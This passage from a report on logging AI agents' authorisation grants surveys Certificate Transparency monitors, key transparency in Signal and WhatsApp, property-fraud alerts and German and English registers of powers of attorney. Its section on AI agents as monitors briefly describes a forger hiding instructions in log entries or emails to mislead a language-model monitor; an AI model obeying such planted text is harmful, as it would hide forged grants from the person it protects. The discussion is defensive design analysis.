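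The discovery also took some luck. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most DNS software does not, so Fina's certificates would have worked just as well on devices that trusted Fina even if Fina had never logged them. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

### How much do monitoring services miss?

Most domain owners rely on a monitoring service to read the certificate logs, which are too large for them to read on their own. Li, Lin and colleagues calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* that even the smallest sufficient set of logs grew by 28 GB a day in 2018. In October 2018 and January 2019, they asked five monitoring services for all the valid certificates of 6,000 websites. Nobody has a complete list to check the answers against, so the researchers pooled the results from all five services and counted the certificates each had left out.

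None of the five services returned every certificate in the pooled list. For 982 of the most popular sites, they missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the certificates. For 5,000 less popular sites, they missed between 0.1% and 22.2%, depending on the service and the popularity of the sites. The true gaps may be larger, since the pooled list would not include a certificate that all five missed.

At least one of the companies disputes the results. In *Reliability of Monitors*, Kimura (2023) asked on a mailing list whether anyone had fixed the problem. Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, which runs the monitor Cert Spotter, replied that there was no credible evidence of a serious problem. He wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results and could not name any missing certificate that browsers would have accepted.

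Ayer has a product to defend, but a second study partly supports him. For *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues queried six monitoring services about 3,996 domains every day from 25 January to 16 March 2020. They collected 964,050 different certificates. Every service failed at some point to return some of them, and the share ranged from 8.4% to 65.7% across services. Many of these gaps were temporary. Cert Spotter and crt.sh, a free search service, eventually returned every certificate, and the researchers found no bugs in Cert Spotter. Entrust's service never returned 54% of the certificates.

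The researchers identified 14 possible faults across the six services. One was that Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so an attacker could easily hide a certificate by requesting it for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which browsers treat as Facebook's ordinary address. A forger could try the same trick on a grant log by writing Ana's address as "Ana@Mail.example". If the bank ignores case but Ana's monitor doesn't, the bank would charge her card and her monitor wouldn't find the grant.

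These percentages are more than six years old, and Facebook and Google have fixed some of the faults. More recently, some services couldn't keep up with the logs. Goessens (2024), in *Backlog on monitored logs ?*, asked why certificates were taking at least a week to appear on crt.sh. Its operator, Sectigo, replied in January 2025 that slow hardware had left 760 million entries waiting. The service caught up at about the end of April. That month, Stradling (2025), in *Problems monitoring Yeti2025*, reported another backlog of 90 million entries from a single log, which limited how fast each reader could download. Cloudflare's monitor was about 100 million entries behind on the same log, because it could read 70 entries a second but needed to read 120.

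In the discussion that followed, Matt Palmer, who once ran a CT log, explained why log operators neglect readers. A CA can't issue usable certificates unless logs accept new entries, so CAs make sure there is enough capacity for writing, but they lose nothing if monitors can't read the logs. A grant log would have the same problem if issuers paid for it, though it would be easier to read because, by the earlier estimate, a million agents would add just over one grant a second. If the log also recorded every half-hourly renewal, it would grow by more than 550 entries a second, over four times the rate that Cloudflare's monitor couldn't keep up with.

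### Who is to blame when a monitor stays silent?

If Ana's monitor sends her nothing for a month, it may have had nothing to report, or it may have missed or hidden a forged grant. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) examines this problem with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exist within a mathematical model. Treitz examines whether CT can identify everyone responsible when a browser accepts a false certificate, without blaming anyone innocent.

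CT can do this for a dishonest CA if the log and the monitor are honest. But if the monitor sees the false certificate and ignores it, nobody can prove that it did, because a monitor that never received the certificate would behave the same way. Treitz sketches a remedy in which the monitor signs a receipt for what it has seen. Receipts make it possible to assign blame correctly in the model even if the CA, log and monitor are all dishonest. Nobody has yet turned the idea into a detailed proposal.

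For Ana, a receipt could be a signed daily statement that the first 8,214,000 entries in the log contain exactly two grants in her name. If she later found a third among those entries, the statement and an inclusion proof would show that the monitor's count was wrong, but not whether the monitor had made a mistake or helped the forger. Any claim she had would depend on her contract, as Palmer noted in reply to Kimura, and a free service may have promised her nothing.

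It would be better if Ana could check for herself that the monitor had left nothing out. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) proposes a way for domain owners to do this. The log puts each batch of new certificates into an extra Merkle tree, sorted by domain name read from right to left, so that all the names ending in example.org are next to each other. As with the sorted tree of revoked grants, a domain owner can check the entries on either side of that range to see whether the monitoring service has left anything out. The proofs are about 24 Kb per log per day, and at least one honest reader still has to check the log's sorting. The design also needs the second version of CT, which Treitz did not find in any implementation. A new grant log could include such a tree from the start, sorted by principal.

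### Do people respond to alerts?

Even a perfect monitor can only send Ana a message. Some evidence of how people respond to such messages comes from the land register of England and Wales. Fraudsters sometimes impersonate a homeowner to sell or mortgage the home, and a free service, Property Alert, sends an email when someone applies to change the register. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) describes owners who received an alert, went to the property, and found the locks changed and a "For Sale" sign outside. They contacted the registry, which cancelled the transfer.

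Few owners have signed up for HM Land Registry's property alerts. Property Reporter's *HM Land Registry property alerts reach nearly 860,000* reports 857,432 registrations between 2013 and mid-2025, covering about 3% of homes. New registrations peaked at 178,086 in 2022 and fell to just over 100,000 in each of the next two years (LandlordZONE, *Landlords urged to join fight against property title scams*). Active accounts have since grown by 14.6% in a year to more than 900,000 (HM Land Registry, 2026). One account can cover ten properties, including a relative's (HM Land Registry, *Property Alert*), so the number of accounts is only a rough guide to the number of homes covered.

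Owners who don't sign up may have judged the risk correctly. Between 2020 and 2025 the registry stopped fraudulent applications against just over 300 properties, or about 60 a year. But if so few people sign up for free alerts about their homes, even fewer would probably sign up for alerts about a calendar or a payment card, so alerts about grants would have to be on by default.

Many online services already send alerts by default when someone logs in to an account. Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, tested how people respond to these alerts. They recruited 229 people for what they presented as a psychological test and had them create accounts. Later, some participants received an alert about their own login, while others received one about a login they had not made. Everyone had two days to react. Most participants recognised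 their own logins, but only 22% of those who should have changed their password did so. Many were confused about how to respond, even though the alert told them what to do. People might take more care over a bank account than over an account for a study.

We can put these figures into the earlier formula for expected harm. Suppose the intruder who booked hotels at the expense of Ana's employer instead forges a grant in Ana's name, and can again charge €2,000 a day for 30 days. The chance that the forgery has to enter the log is still 90%.

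| How the alert reaches the principal | Chance of detection | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No log | 0% | €60,000 |
| Ana has to sign up (3% do), then act (22% do) | 0.6% | €59,700 |
| Alerts are on by default, and 22% act | 20% | €48,900 |
| The employer's monitor, as in the earlier example | 68% | €21,700 |

People who sign up are probably more attentive than average, so the second row may be too pessimistic. But only a large improvement would bring Ana's protection close to her employer's.

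Homeowners also have more time than Ana would. The registry sends its alert when the application arrives, and half the applications to change ownership records take more than eight days to complete. A grant to an agent usually takes effect at once. A bank could create a similar delay by holding unusually large grants for a day after logging them, so that Ana could object before any money moved. But she would then have to plan those grants a day ahead, which defeats much of the purpose of an agent that can rebook a cancelled flight.

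### Can a few experts protect everyone?

Perhaps most principals don't need to check the grants themselves. Outsiders found the certificates for 1.1.1.1, and within about a day of Zhang's message, other volunteers had found more suspect Fina certificates, including one for Oracle's address 2.2.2.2. Ayer describes a similar case in *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. After someone questioned a single certificate on a mailing list, he searched SSLMate's 51-terabyte copy of every CT log to see how widespread the fault was.

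These experts could tell from the certificates themselves that something was wrong. Network engineers know that 1.1.1.1 belongs to Cloudflare. The Fina certificates also named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and domains that mostly did not exist. Even so, outsiders reported the problem only after more than 18 months had passed since the first certificate.

Experts could find some faults in a grant log in the same way. They could look for grants without an expiry date, issuers acting for domains they have no right to represent, or an unknown agent that collects thousands of grants in an hour, as the Google Docs worm did. But a forged grant that lets a travel agent spend €600 from Ana's card would look like a genuine one. A stranger can't tell whether Ana meant to make it, and can't ask her if the log hides her name to protect her privacy. Treitz's model has the same limit, because the monitor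 can recognise a false certificate only if the domain owner has told it which ones are correct.

### Comparing the log with a list of genuine grants

A program on Ana's phone could keep that information for her by saving a copy of each grant when she authorises an agent. It would then check the log and alert her only about grants it had not saved. Some messaging apps already check a user's own encryption keys automatically. The program should detect most forgeries, but it would not help if someone tricked her into approving a malicious agent, because it would have saved that grant too.

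Its weakness is that Ana's list will have gaps, and each gap produces a false alarm. She may authorise one agent from her work laptop and another over the phone, and her employer may make a grant on her behalf.

The land register gives a rough idea of how rare forgeries might be. The registry stops fraud on about 60 properties a year, out of more than 4 million completed applications, or about 1.5 in 100,000. This leaves out any fraud it missed, and forging grants may be easier or more tempting. Suppose that a million people each make 24 grants a year, that forgers add 360 more, and that the program recognises 95% of forgeries but has no record of 2% of genuine grants.

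| | An alert for every grant | An alert only for grants missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per year | 24 million | 480,000 |
| Alerts per person | 24 a year | About one every two years |
| Forged grants among them | 360 | 342 |
| Chance that an alert is about a forgery | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,400 |

The program catches slightly fewer forgeries than alerts for everything would. However, people might still read an alert that comes once every two years, whereas Markert and colleagues warn that reporting every login contributes to warning fatigue. But if only 22% of people act on the alerts, the program stops 75 of the 360 forgeries.

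If the program suspended every unfamiliar grant without waiting for an answer, it would stop all 342 forgeries that it recognised, but it would also suspend 480,000 genuine grants, sometimes while an agent was rebooking a flight. Better lists would help more. If they omitted only one genuine grant in a thousand, there would be 24,000 false alarms a year, and one alert in 71 would be about a forgery. Such lists would require every issuer to send Ana's program a copy of each grant she makes, through a channel that a forger could not also use.

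Companies can more easily check the grants issued in their name, because they can require staff to authorise agents through a single system that keeps a list of them. Cloudflare's experience suggests companies also have to keep the list accurate and make sure alerts reach someone who will act on them.

### AI agents as monitors

An AI agent could read the log for Ana and compare each entry with what she is doing. It could see from her calendar that the Lisbon trip ended on the 12th and ask whether the travel agent still needs her card. A program that compares two lists would not detect this. The agent could also explain an alert in plain language and offer to revoke the grant, which might help people like the participants who received a warning and did not know what to do.

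To judge entries this way, the monitoring agent has to read Ana's calendar and probably her mail, so she has to give it a broad grant too. A forger could also try to influence the monitor, by choosing some of the text in a log entry, such as the agent's name, and by sending Ana an email that appears to confirm the grant. A language model that reads both might conclude that the grant is genuine, or follow instructions hidden in the text. If the company behind the travel agent also supplied the monitor, one intruder might control both agents.

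Ana could reduce these risks by choosing a monitor from another company and giving it permission to read and warn her, but not to spend, send or approve anything. She would still have trouble telling whether it was doing its job. A signed receipt would show the monitor had seen a forged entry, but not that it had judged the entry sensibly.

Ana would learn more from regular tests of her agent. Li and colleagues suggest that certificate authorities issue certificates for test domains and check whether monitors find them. Ana's bank could similarly log an occasional fake grant in her name, which every service would refuse to honour, and see whether her agent warned her.

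## What can be learned from logging encryption keys in messaging apps?

Signal's messaging app uses a method called *key transparency*. It regularly looks up its owner's account in a log of encryption keys and checks that every key listed for that account belongs to the owner's devices. Ana's phone would have to do the same kind of check with a grant log. Signal's log records which key goes with which account and contains no messages. The owner doesn't have to read anything, and strangers can't browse the log.

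### How a false key exposes a conversation

In end-to-end encryption, the sender's app encrypts each message with the recipient's public key, and only the private key on the recipient's phone can decrypt it. But the sender's app has to get the public key from the provider's server. Suppose Ana's colleague Ben wants to message her, and an attacker controls that server. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, describes an attack that would run like this:

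1. The attacker creates a new key pair and lists the public key under Ana's phone number.
2. Ben's app fetches that key and encrypts his message with it.
3. The attacker decrypts and reads the message, encrypts it again with Ana's real key, and forwards it.

Neither Ana nor Ben would notice the attack. Yen, who works at Signal, considers it very unlikely because it would take a malicious insider or someone who could get past the security of major cloud providers. But a government might also want a provider to carry out the attack. transparency.dev's *Key Transparency offers tamper-evident key discovery* cites a proposal by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two British intelligence officials, to add "ghost keys" to accounts without notifying the users.

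Ana and Ben could always have detected a false key by meeting and comparing "safety numbers", long codes that depend on their keys. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are talking to*, almost nobody compared these numbers.

### Hiding names from strangers

If the provider published its directory the way Certificate Transparency (CT) logs publish certificates, Ana's app could search it for false keys, but anyone could read every user's phone number. Hashing the numbers would hardly help, because anyone could hash every possible number and look for matches.

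Key transparency uses a *verifiable random function* (VRF) instead. This works like a hash function with a secret key that only the provider has. Each input has exactly one correct output, and the provider can prove that an output is correct without revealing the key. A stranger therefore can't compute where Ana's entry is, and the provider can't show Ana one position for it and Ben another.

McMillion and Linker (2026), in *Key Transparency Protocol*, a draft from an IETF working group, combine these parts:

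```
index       = VRF(secret key, phone number and version)
commitment  = HMAC(fixed key, random opening, phone number, version, public key)
leaf        = SHA-256(0x02 ‖ index ‖ commitment)
```

The commitment fixes Ana's public key without revealing it. When the provider shows someone the key, it also supplies the *opening*, 16 random bytes used to compute the commitment. When Ana changes her key, the provider adds a new version with a new index.

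The leaves form a *prefix tree*, in which each bit of the index determines whether the path goes left or right. After each batch of changes, the provider adds the prefix tree's root and the time to a second tree, the log tree, which works like a CT log. The prefix tree makes entries easy to find, and the log tree makes it possible to check that the provider hasn't rewritten the history.

### One lookup

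Suppose Ana has changed her key once, so the directory contains versions 0 and 1. Real indexes have 256 bits, but four are enough for a directory with five entries:

```
                    root
              /              \
            0                  1
          /   \              /    \
       0010   0101         10     1101
                          /   \
                       1001   1011
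```

Ben's app looks her up as follows:

1. It sends Ana's phone number to the server.
2. The server returns the indexes for four versions, with a VRF proof for each. Version 0 is at 0101 and version 1 at 1011. Version 2 would be at 0111 and version 3 at 1110.
3. The app follows each path. It finds versions 0 and 1. The path to 0111 ends at the leaf 0101, and the path to 1110 ends at 1101, so versions 2 and 3 don't exist.
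4. The server supplies the public key and opening for version 1, and the app checks them against the commitment in that leaf.
5. With the three leaves it has reached and the hashes of the other two, the app calculates the root. It then checks that this root is in the log tree and that the log tree has valid signatures.

The app looks up versions 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on until one is missing, and then searches between the last version it found and the missing one. All apps search in the same order, so the provider can't prove to Ben that version 1 is the latest while proving to Ana that version 0 is. In a directory with two billion entries, each path would need about 31 hashes, or 1 kB, and each VRF proof takes 80 bytes. Ben's four lookups would total a little over 4 kB, though a real search may check several snapshots of the directory.

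Ana's app runs the same search on her own number and expects to find version 1. If an attacker has added a false key, the app will find version 2. The attacker can't hide the change by restoring the real key, because that creates version 3. The protocol marks some snapshots at regular intervals for owners to check, so Ana's app doesn't need to check every one.

With an ordinary certificate log, a domain owner has to download the whole log or trust a monitoring service, and those services have missed certificates. With a messaging key log, Ana's app can check from the proof that no newer key exists under her number. A stranger who obtained the whole tree would see only random-looking values.

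The server could still reveal too much by answering anyone who tries one phone number after another. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) therefore lets providers require a login, limit the number of requests or allow searches only for contacts. But providers must always let owners check their own entries, because a refusal would look the same as an attempt to hide something.

### What auditors check

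A dishonest provider could keep two directories, one that shows Ana her real key and one that shows Ben a false key for her. Outside auditors make this harder. For each new snapshot, an auditor checks that the added leaves were not there before and that the provider hasn't removed any leaves too early, then recalculates the roots and signs the result. Honest auditors sign only one history, so the provider can't get valid signatures for both directories.

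Auditors see indexes and commitments, but no phone numbers or keys. They can count the changes and see roughly when each one happened. McMillion notes that a provider can obscure the number and timing of changes by adding fake entries, which auditors can't tell from real ones.

Auditors also can't tell whether a key belongs to Ana. If an attacker adds a false key through the normal process, the new snapshot still passes the audit. Only Ana's app can detect that the key isn't hers.

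Signal's app requires signatures from three auditors, run by Signal itself, Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits (2026) wrote its auditing software from scratch to avoid repeating mistakes in Signal's code, and runs its auditor unpaid. The app accepts signatures up to seven days old, so a malicious server could show different directories to different people for at most a week before warnings appeared.

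### From CONIKS to Signal

The design goes back to CONIKS. *Another Take At Public Key Distribution* (Perrin, 2015) explains that CONIKS publishes only the root of its tree at regular intervals and keeps the list of names and keys private, whereas a CT log publishes everything in the clear. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that users could monitor their own keys by downloading less than 20 kB a day, even if the provider had billions of users.

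*Parakeet* (2023) dealt with the problems of running such a directory at full scale. WhatsApp's open-source key directory uses some of its methods and those of an earlier system, SEEMless. In *Formal Analysis of Multi-Device Group Messaging in WhatsApp*, Albrecht, Dowling and Jones (2025) put the service at more than two billion users. They had to reverse-engineer parts of the app because WhatsApp publishes neither its source code nor full documentation. An open-source directory is less useful if users can't see how the app checks it.

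Cloudflare has audited WhatsApp's directory since September 2024, checking that its snapshots are consecutive and that each has a unique hash. Anyone can repeat these checks on their own computer with a free tool described in Cloudflare's *Monitor the Auditor*. Apple's iMessage also has a log, which supports its Contact Key Verification feature. *Auditing Key Transparency*, by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, includes Apple's log in its history of the field.

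Signal introduced its version on 11 August 2026. The app checks its owner's entries automatically, but Ben has to tap a button to check Ana's, and he needs her phone number. If he knows only her username, they have to compare safety numbers as before. The Next Web points out that Cloudflare now audits both Signal and WhatsApp, which gives one company a large role in private messaging. Signal has two other auditors, which reduces this risk because a false directory would need all three signatures.

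The IETF's work on a common standard began in September 2023 with a proposal for a working group. McMillion's architecture document was on the agenda of the IETF's steering group for 3 December 2026 and had enough support to pass. The protocol is still with the working group. Both are much further along than the drafts for logging agents.

The published accounts of Signal's system do not report any case of it catching a false key. They show that a company can run a private, searchable log for a very large number of people, but not how often the log would expose an attack.

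### Ana's grants as a directory entry

In a directory of grants, the principal would take the place of the phone number, and the set of live grants would take the place of the key. After Ana authorised her travel agent, her entry might look like this:

```
label         ana@mail.example
version       5
index         VRF(log's secret key, label and version)
commitment    HMAC(fixed key, random opening, label, version, value)

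value         4f9a61c07be25d13   travel agent may charge payment card 1,
                                 up to 600 EUR, airlines and hotels only,
                                 until 31 December
              91d2e07a5c3bf846   travel agent may read calendar,
                                 until 6 January
```

The public would see only the index and the commitment. If Ana withdrew the card grant on 12 December, the log would add version 6, which contains only the calendar grant. If the agent then tried to book another hotel, the bank would look up Ana's entry. It would find versions 0, 1 and 3 but not 7, and then it would find 5 and 6. Version 6 is therefore the latest, and it doesn't include the card grant, so the bank would refuse the payment. An ordinary append-only log can't give the bank such a short proof that a grant is still in force.

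The bank doesn't need to know about Ana's calendar, so the value could be the root of a small tree of grants, sorted by grant id. The bank could then get one grant from the log, or proof that it is missing, without seeing the others.

If the bank looked Ana up before every payment, the log's operator would learn when her agent was spending money. McMillion's architecture avoids this problem in anonymous messaging by having the sender fetch a proof of their own entry and include it in the message. The recipient can check the proof without contacting the log, but accepts it only if it is recent. Ana's agent could similarly fetch a fresh proof every hour and show it to each service. The operator would then see only the hourly requests, but a withdrawn grant might keep working for up to an hour.

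The commitments also make it easier to delete personal data. If Ana asks the operator to erase an old grant, the operator can delete the grant and its opening, and the remaining commitment reveals nothing about her. The old index has to stay until the snapshots containing it expire. Anyone who might later need to prove the grant would have to keep their own copy of the opening.

### What Ana's phone doesn't know

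Signal's automatic check works well because the app created the keys and has a record of which ones to expect. Ana's phone would have an incomplete list of her grants, so most of its warnings would be false alarms.

The log could require Ana's phone to sign every new version of her entry. Every grant would then go through her phone, and services could reject versions it hadn't signed. But she couldn't authorise an agent without her phone, and if she lost it, she would need a safe way to register a new one. This requirement also wouldn't prevent consent phishing. Signal has a similar limit, since its check doesn't show whether someone else has taken over an account. The Next Web reports that Russian hackers attacked Signal accounts through linked devices and recovery keys rather than by attacking the encryption.

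Even a reliable check needs a clear warning. If Signal's app finds an unexpected key, it shows a message that automatic verification is "currently unavailable for your device". Trail of Bits notes that the feature can be unavailable for other reasons, so users may mistake an attack for a technical fault. A warning about Ana's grants should at least name the unfamiliar agent and include an option to block it.

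Companies would have more trouble than Ana. Dozens of managers might authorise agents for her employer, and no single device would have a record of every grant. The company could give each department its own label, so that managers saw only grants they were likely to recognise. But a forger could then invent a department, such as labs.employer.example, and nobody would think to look it up. A CT monitor can find every certificate under a company's domain because the names are readable, but a VRF gives similar names unrelated indexes, so the company would have to know the exact label to find the forgery. It could fix this by listing its departments in one main entry, if services refused every label not on the list.

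Signal has one directory for all its users, but the issuers of Ana's grants, such as her bank, her calendar provider and her employer, might each run their own log. A proof that one log contains no other grants in her name doesn't rule out such grants in the others. McMillion describes a solution for messaging services run by several companies, in which the part of an address after the @ determines which log to search. Services could similarly look for all of Ana's grants in the log for her mail provider, mail.example, but the provider would then learn about her bank and her travel company unless issuers hid those details from it.

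A week-long split view would also be more serious when money is at stake. An intruder charging €2,000 a day could take €14,000 before the old signatures expired. A grant log would therefore need fresh auditor signatures within hours or minutes. Services would also have to refuse payments if signatures stopped arriving, so a failure at one auditor could stop everyone's agents from making payments. When Signal's auditors fail, users can still compare safety numbers.

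### Privacy from researchers

Hiding a directory's entries from strangers also hides them from people who look for abuse. The outsiders who found the false certificates for 1.1.1.1 could not have searched a directory with hidden entries.

| | Public certificate log | Directory with hidden entries |
|---|---|---|
| What a stranger can see | Every name and certificate | Nothing about a person without the operator's help |
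| How an owner finds their entries | By reading the whole log or using a monitor | By looking up their own name, with proof that the result is complete |
| What an outside auditor can check | The log's structure and every entry's contents | The log's structure, but not the contents |
| What a researcher can search for | Suspicious names and faulty certificates | Nothing |

Messaging apps lose little by hiding their key directories. A public key looks like a random number, so a stranger who had the whole directory still couldn't tell Ana's real key from a false one. But strangers can sometimes judge the contents of a grant, and a public log would let them spot a flood of grants like the one to the "Google Docs" worm. In a hidden directory, that flood would look like any other batch of changes, or like fake entries added to hide the real number of changes.

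If the operator of a public register of agents published how many people had authorised each agent, the register could expose such a worm without naming anyone who had approved it. But those counts would also help attackers choose their targets, and researchers would have to trust the operator's figures.

Another possibility is to have an outside company store the directory and see all the names, values and lookups, which McMillion calls third-party management. The company could search the grants for abuse, which an ordinary auditor can't do. But an intruder there could read everyone's grants, and a government could demand them.

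Without outside readers, a forged grant in Ana's name would be visible only to her phone, the log's operator and the services that received it. McMillion and Linker warn that users who stay offline for too long may miss a false entry because old snapshots expire. Someone who had lost their phone, or had never set up the automatic check, would have no one else checking for forged grants on their behalf.

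## What do public registers of powers of attorney and signatories show?

Commercial registers list the people who may sign for a business but not the contracts they sign. Like certificate logs, they are open to anyone. Registers of personal powers of attorney are harder to search, mostly to protect privacy, which is also why Signal hides its users' phone numbers. Both kinds of register are backed by laws that determine who bears the loss when someone acts for another without authority. The drafts for logging AI agents have no such laws behind them.

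### Prokura in the German commercial register

Local courts run Germany's commercial register, which has existed in its current form since 1861. It lists each company's managing directors and other representatives and shows whether they may sign alone. Anyone may search it without giving a reason, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *Business registers in EU countries*.

Some of those representatives hold a general commercial power called *Prokura*, which a business usually gives to senior employees. The German Commercial Code fixes most of its content:

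- The holder may carry out any transaction or lawsuit that running a commercial business involves, but may sell or mortgage land only with an additional power (section 49).
- The employer may set further limits, but these generally have no effect on outsiders (section 50).
- The employer can revoke the power at any time, and the holder can't transfer it to anyone else (section 52).
- The owner of the business must file both the grant and its end with the register (section 53).

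To file a grant, the owner applies through a notary, who certifies the application. The notary and the court check that the application is in order and that the fact belongs in the register, but they don't generally check whether the fact is true.

IHK's *Authorizations in Germany*, a guide from the German chambers of commerce, explains that Prokura is valid from the moment the owner grants it, even if it isn't registered yet. In Sharif's Agent PKI, by contrast, services must refuse an unlogged certificate. A German court can fine an owner who fails to file, but the owner has a stronger reason to keep the register up to date, since they could otherwise have to honour a contract that a former employee signed.

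### A dismissed signatory sells fifty crates of juice

*Anschauungsfälle zur Publizität des Handelsregisters (§ 15 HGB)*, a set of teaching cases by Bezzenberger at the University of Potsdam, works through an example in which V owns a drinks wholesaler, P holds Prokura, and K runs an inn.

1. On 1 March, V revokes P's Prokura.
2. On 2 March, P sells K fifty crates of juice in V's name.
3. On 20 March, the register records that P's Prokura has ended.
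4. On 22 March, the court publishes the entry.

The revocation took effect at once, so P had no authority on 2 March. But under section 15, V can't rely on an unregistered revocation against someone who didn't know about it. K can therefore demand the juice at the agreed price.

K is protected even without having checked the register. Universität Trier's *Vertiefung im Handels- und Gesellschaftsrecht*, a set of lecture slides, explains that only actual knowledge of the revocation removes this protection. The same would apply if V had never registered P's Prokura, because the rule protects people's confidence that nothing has changed.

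Because V delayed updating the register, K can choose whether to enforce the deal or get out of it. If the price of juice has fallen, K can point out that P had no authority, and V can't demand payment. V could still make the contract binding by approving it, unless K withdraws first.

| When P makes the sale | Can K hold V to it? | Can V hold K to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before V revokes the Prokura | Yes | Yes |
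| After the revocation, before publication | Yes, unless K knew of the revocation | Only if V approves the sale before K withdraws |
| In the first 15 days after publication | Only if K neither knew nor should have known | Only if V approves the sale before K withdraws |
| Later | No, unless V approves the sale | Only if V approves the sale before K withdraws |

The 15-day grace period rarely helps another business, because merchants are legally expected to keep themselves informed. The gap between steps 3 and 4 has also disappeared, because since August 2022 an entry has counted as published as soon as it is accessible on the register's website.

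The same question would arise if Ana revoked her travel agent's card grant at 9:00 and the agent booked a hotel at 9:05. An inclusion proof can show when her revocation entered the log, but not who pays for the room. Under a rule like section 15, Ana would pay if the bank approved the charge before her revocation appeared in the log, and the bank would pay if it approved it afterwards. That would give the bank a financial reason to check the log and Ana a financial reason to report a revocation promptly.

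However, such a rule wouldn't make the log complete. German law accepts unregistered grants, so a missing entry doesn't prove that someone lacks authority. To make an unlogged agent grant worthless, the law would also have to declare it invalid.

### Who must notice a false entry?

Suppose V gives Prokura (a broad commercial power of attorney) to P, but the register lists B by mistake, and B sells goods to K in V's name. Bezzenberger concludes that V must deliver the goods, because V applied for the registration and then failed to check the result.

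An entry that V never asked for is a harder case, closer to a forged grant. The prevailing view among German lawyers is that section 15 does not bind V to the entry, because V did nothing to cause it. Others would hold V to it. Even on the prevailing view, V might be liable under general principles for neglecting to check the register and object to errors.

Austria's commercial register, the Firmenbuch, also lists holders of Prokura. JUSLINE's *§ 15 UGB Publizität des Firmenbuchs* gives an almost identical rule on unregistered facts, except that the 15 days run from the entry itself. Austrian law is more explicit about false entries. If a business notices or should have noticed a false entry and culpably fails to have it removed, people who relied on the entry can generally hold the business to it.

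A grant log needs people to check it, and a duty like this would lead companies to do so. An employer that had to pay for a forged grant after leaving it in the log for a month would probably buy a monitor and make sure someone read its alerts. The same duty would be harsh on Ana, who might lose her savings because she missed a message. Few homeowners sign up even for free alerts about their property. The law could require companies to check the log and leave the cost of forgeries in individuals' names with the bank or the issuer.

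A false entry also doesn't help the person it names as principal. In another of Bezzenberger's cases, the register wrongly lists P as holding Prokura for V, and P cancels a loan that V made to X. V wants the money back early but can't use the false entry against X. A grant log would need the same limit. Otherwise, a company could log a grant it had never made and use it against its customers.

### Short entries and fixed scopes

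A Prokura entry can be very short because the law defines the power. K needs to know only that P holds it and whether P may sign alone. By contrast, a reader of Ana's card grant had to work out what several fields allowed together.

This simplicity leaves V with less control. If V tells P never to spend more than €10,000 and P orders €50,000 of juice, V generally has to pay the supplier but can claim damages from P for ignoring the instruction. German courts make an exception if the supplier conspired with P or if the abuse was obvious, but a supplier who simply didn't know about the limit can enforce the contract.

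Agents don't need such a broad fixed scope, since a bank's software can check Ana's €600 limit in milliseconds. But people who read the log would benefit from standard terms. Banks and travel companies could agree on a scope called "travel booking" that covers flights, trains and hotels, and let Ana fill in only the amount and end date. She would recognise the term in each new grant. It would also cover the train her agent needed when a strike grounded her flight, which was outside the scope "airlines and hotels only".

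The drawback is a broader grant, since the agent could book a train even when Ana wanted only a hotel.

German and Austrian law also keep the registers readable by leaving out lesser powers. A purchasing clerk may have authority to order supplies up to a certain amount, but the register doesn't list it. Most of the authority people use in everyday business is of this kind. Ana's €600 card grant is much more like the clerk's authority than like Prokura, so commercial registers offer little support for publishing it.

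### Personal powers of attorney

In England and Wales, a *lasting power of attorney* lets someone, the donor, choose attorneys to manage their money or make decisions about their care. Attorneys can still use the power after the donor loses the mental capacity to decide. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the power does not exist until the Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency, has registered it. The agency waits four weeks before registering so that people can object.

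Anyone can ask the agency whether a person has a registered attorney, but they receive only basic details and need a good reason to get more. Nobody can browse the whole register. When a bank needs to check a power, the donor or attorney can create an access code that lets the bank see a summary online.

Germany's federal chamber of notaries runs a register of powers of attorney that people prepare in case they become unable to manage their affairs. Registration is voluntary, and only courts and doctors may consult the register. The public therefore can't look up who would manage a person's bank account, although it can look up who may sign for a company.

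The law has reasons for treating company signing authority and personal powers of attorney differently. Anyone dealing with a company has to know who can bind it, and people who sign for one can expect some publicity. A public list of everyone who has appointed a personal attorney would show fraudsters which people might be old or ill.

Public registers still reduce the privacy of company representatives. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/25* (2025) requires states to publish directors' full names and dates of birth through the EU's network of company registers. According to its preamble, a name and a year of birth would often fit several people. This problem is easier to solve for AI agents, because the hash of a key can identify an agent without revealing anything about a person.

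Late revocation of a lasting power raises the same question as the juice case, but the answer in English law doesn't depend on the register, because the Powers of Attorney Act 1971 protects someone who deals with an attorney without knowing that the donor has revoked the power. The register also helps less here because a donor who has lost capacity can't revoke the power, so someone else has to notice the abuse and take it to the Public Guardian or the court.

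### Abuse by a properly appointed attorney

In *Re Buckley* (2013), an elderly woman had appointed her niece under a registered lasting power of attorney. The Public Guardian found that the niece had put £72,000 of her aunt's money into a reptile-breeding business. The Court of Protection, which deals with the affairs of people who lack mental capacity, revoked the power.

The register correctly named the donor and her attorney, a niece, so a bank that checked it would have had every reason to pay. The niece abused her authority in how she spent the money, and an AI agent can likewise do harm within a valid grant. The four-week wait for objections couldn't have prevented the niece's abuse either, because there was nothing wrong with the appointment when the agency registered it.

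Denzil Lush, the judge in the case, warned in 2017, after retiring, that lasting powers of attorney had too few safeguards and said he would never sign one himself. He preferred deputies, whom the court appoints to manage the affairs of people who lack capacity. Deputies usually have to submit yearly accounts and provide a financial guarantee against losses. Attorneys must keep accounts too, but normally nobody asks to see them unless someone raises a concern.

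Lush had decided thousands of disputes over powers of attorney but saw few of the many powers that caused no trouble, so his experience can't show how common abuse is. It does show that abuse can happen even when a power is registered. When an attorney acts against the donor's interests, the court can remove them and prosecutors can charge them with fraud by abuse of position, but both remedies depend on evidence of what the attorney did.

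### The digital EU power of attorney and the Business Wallet

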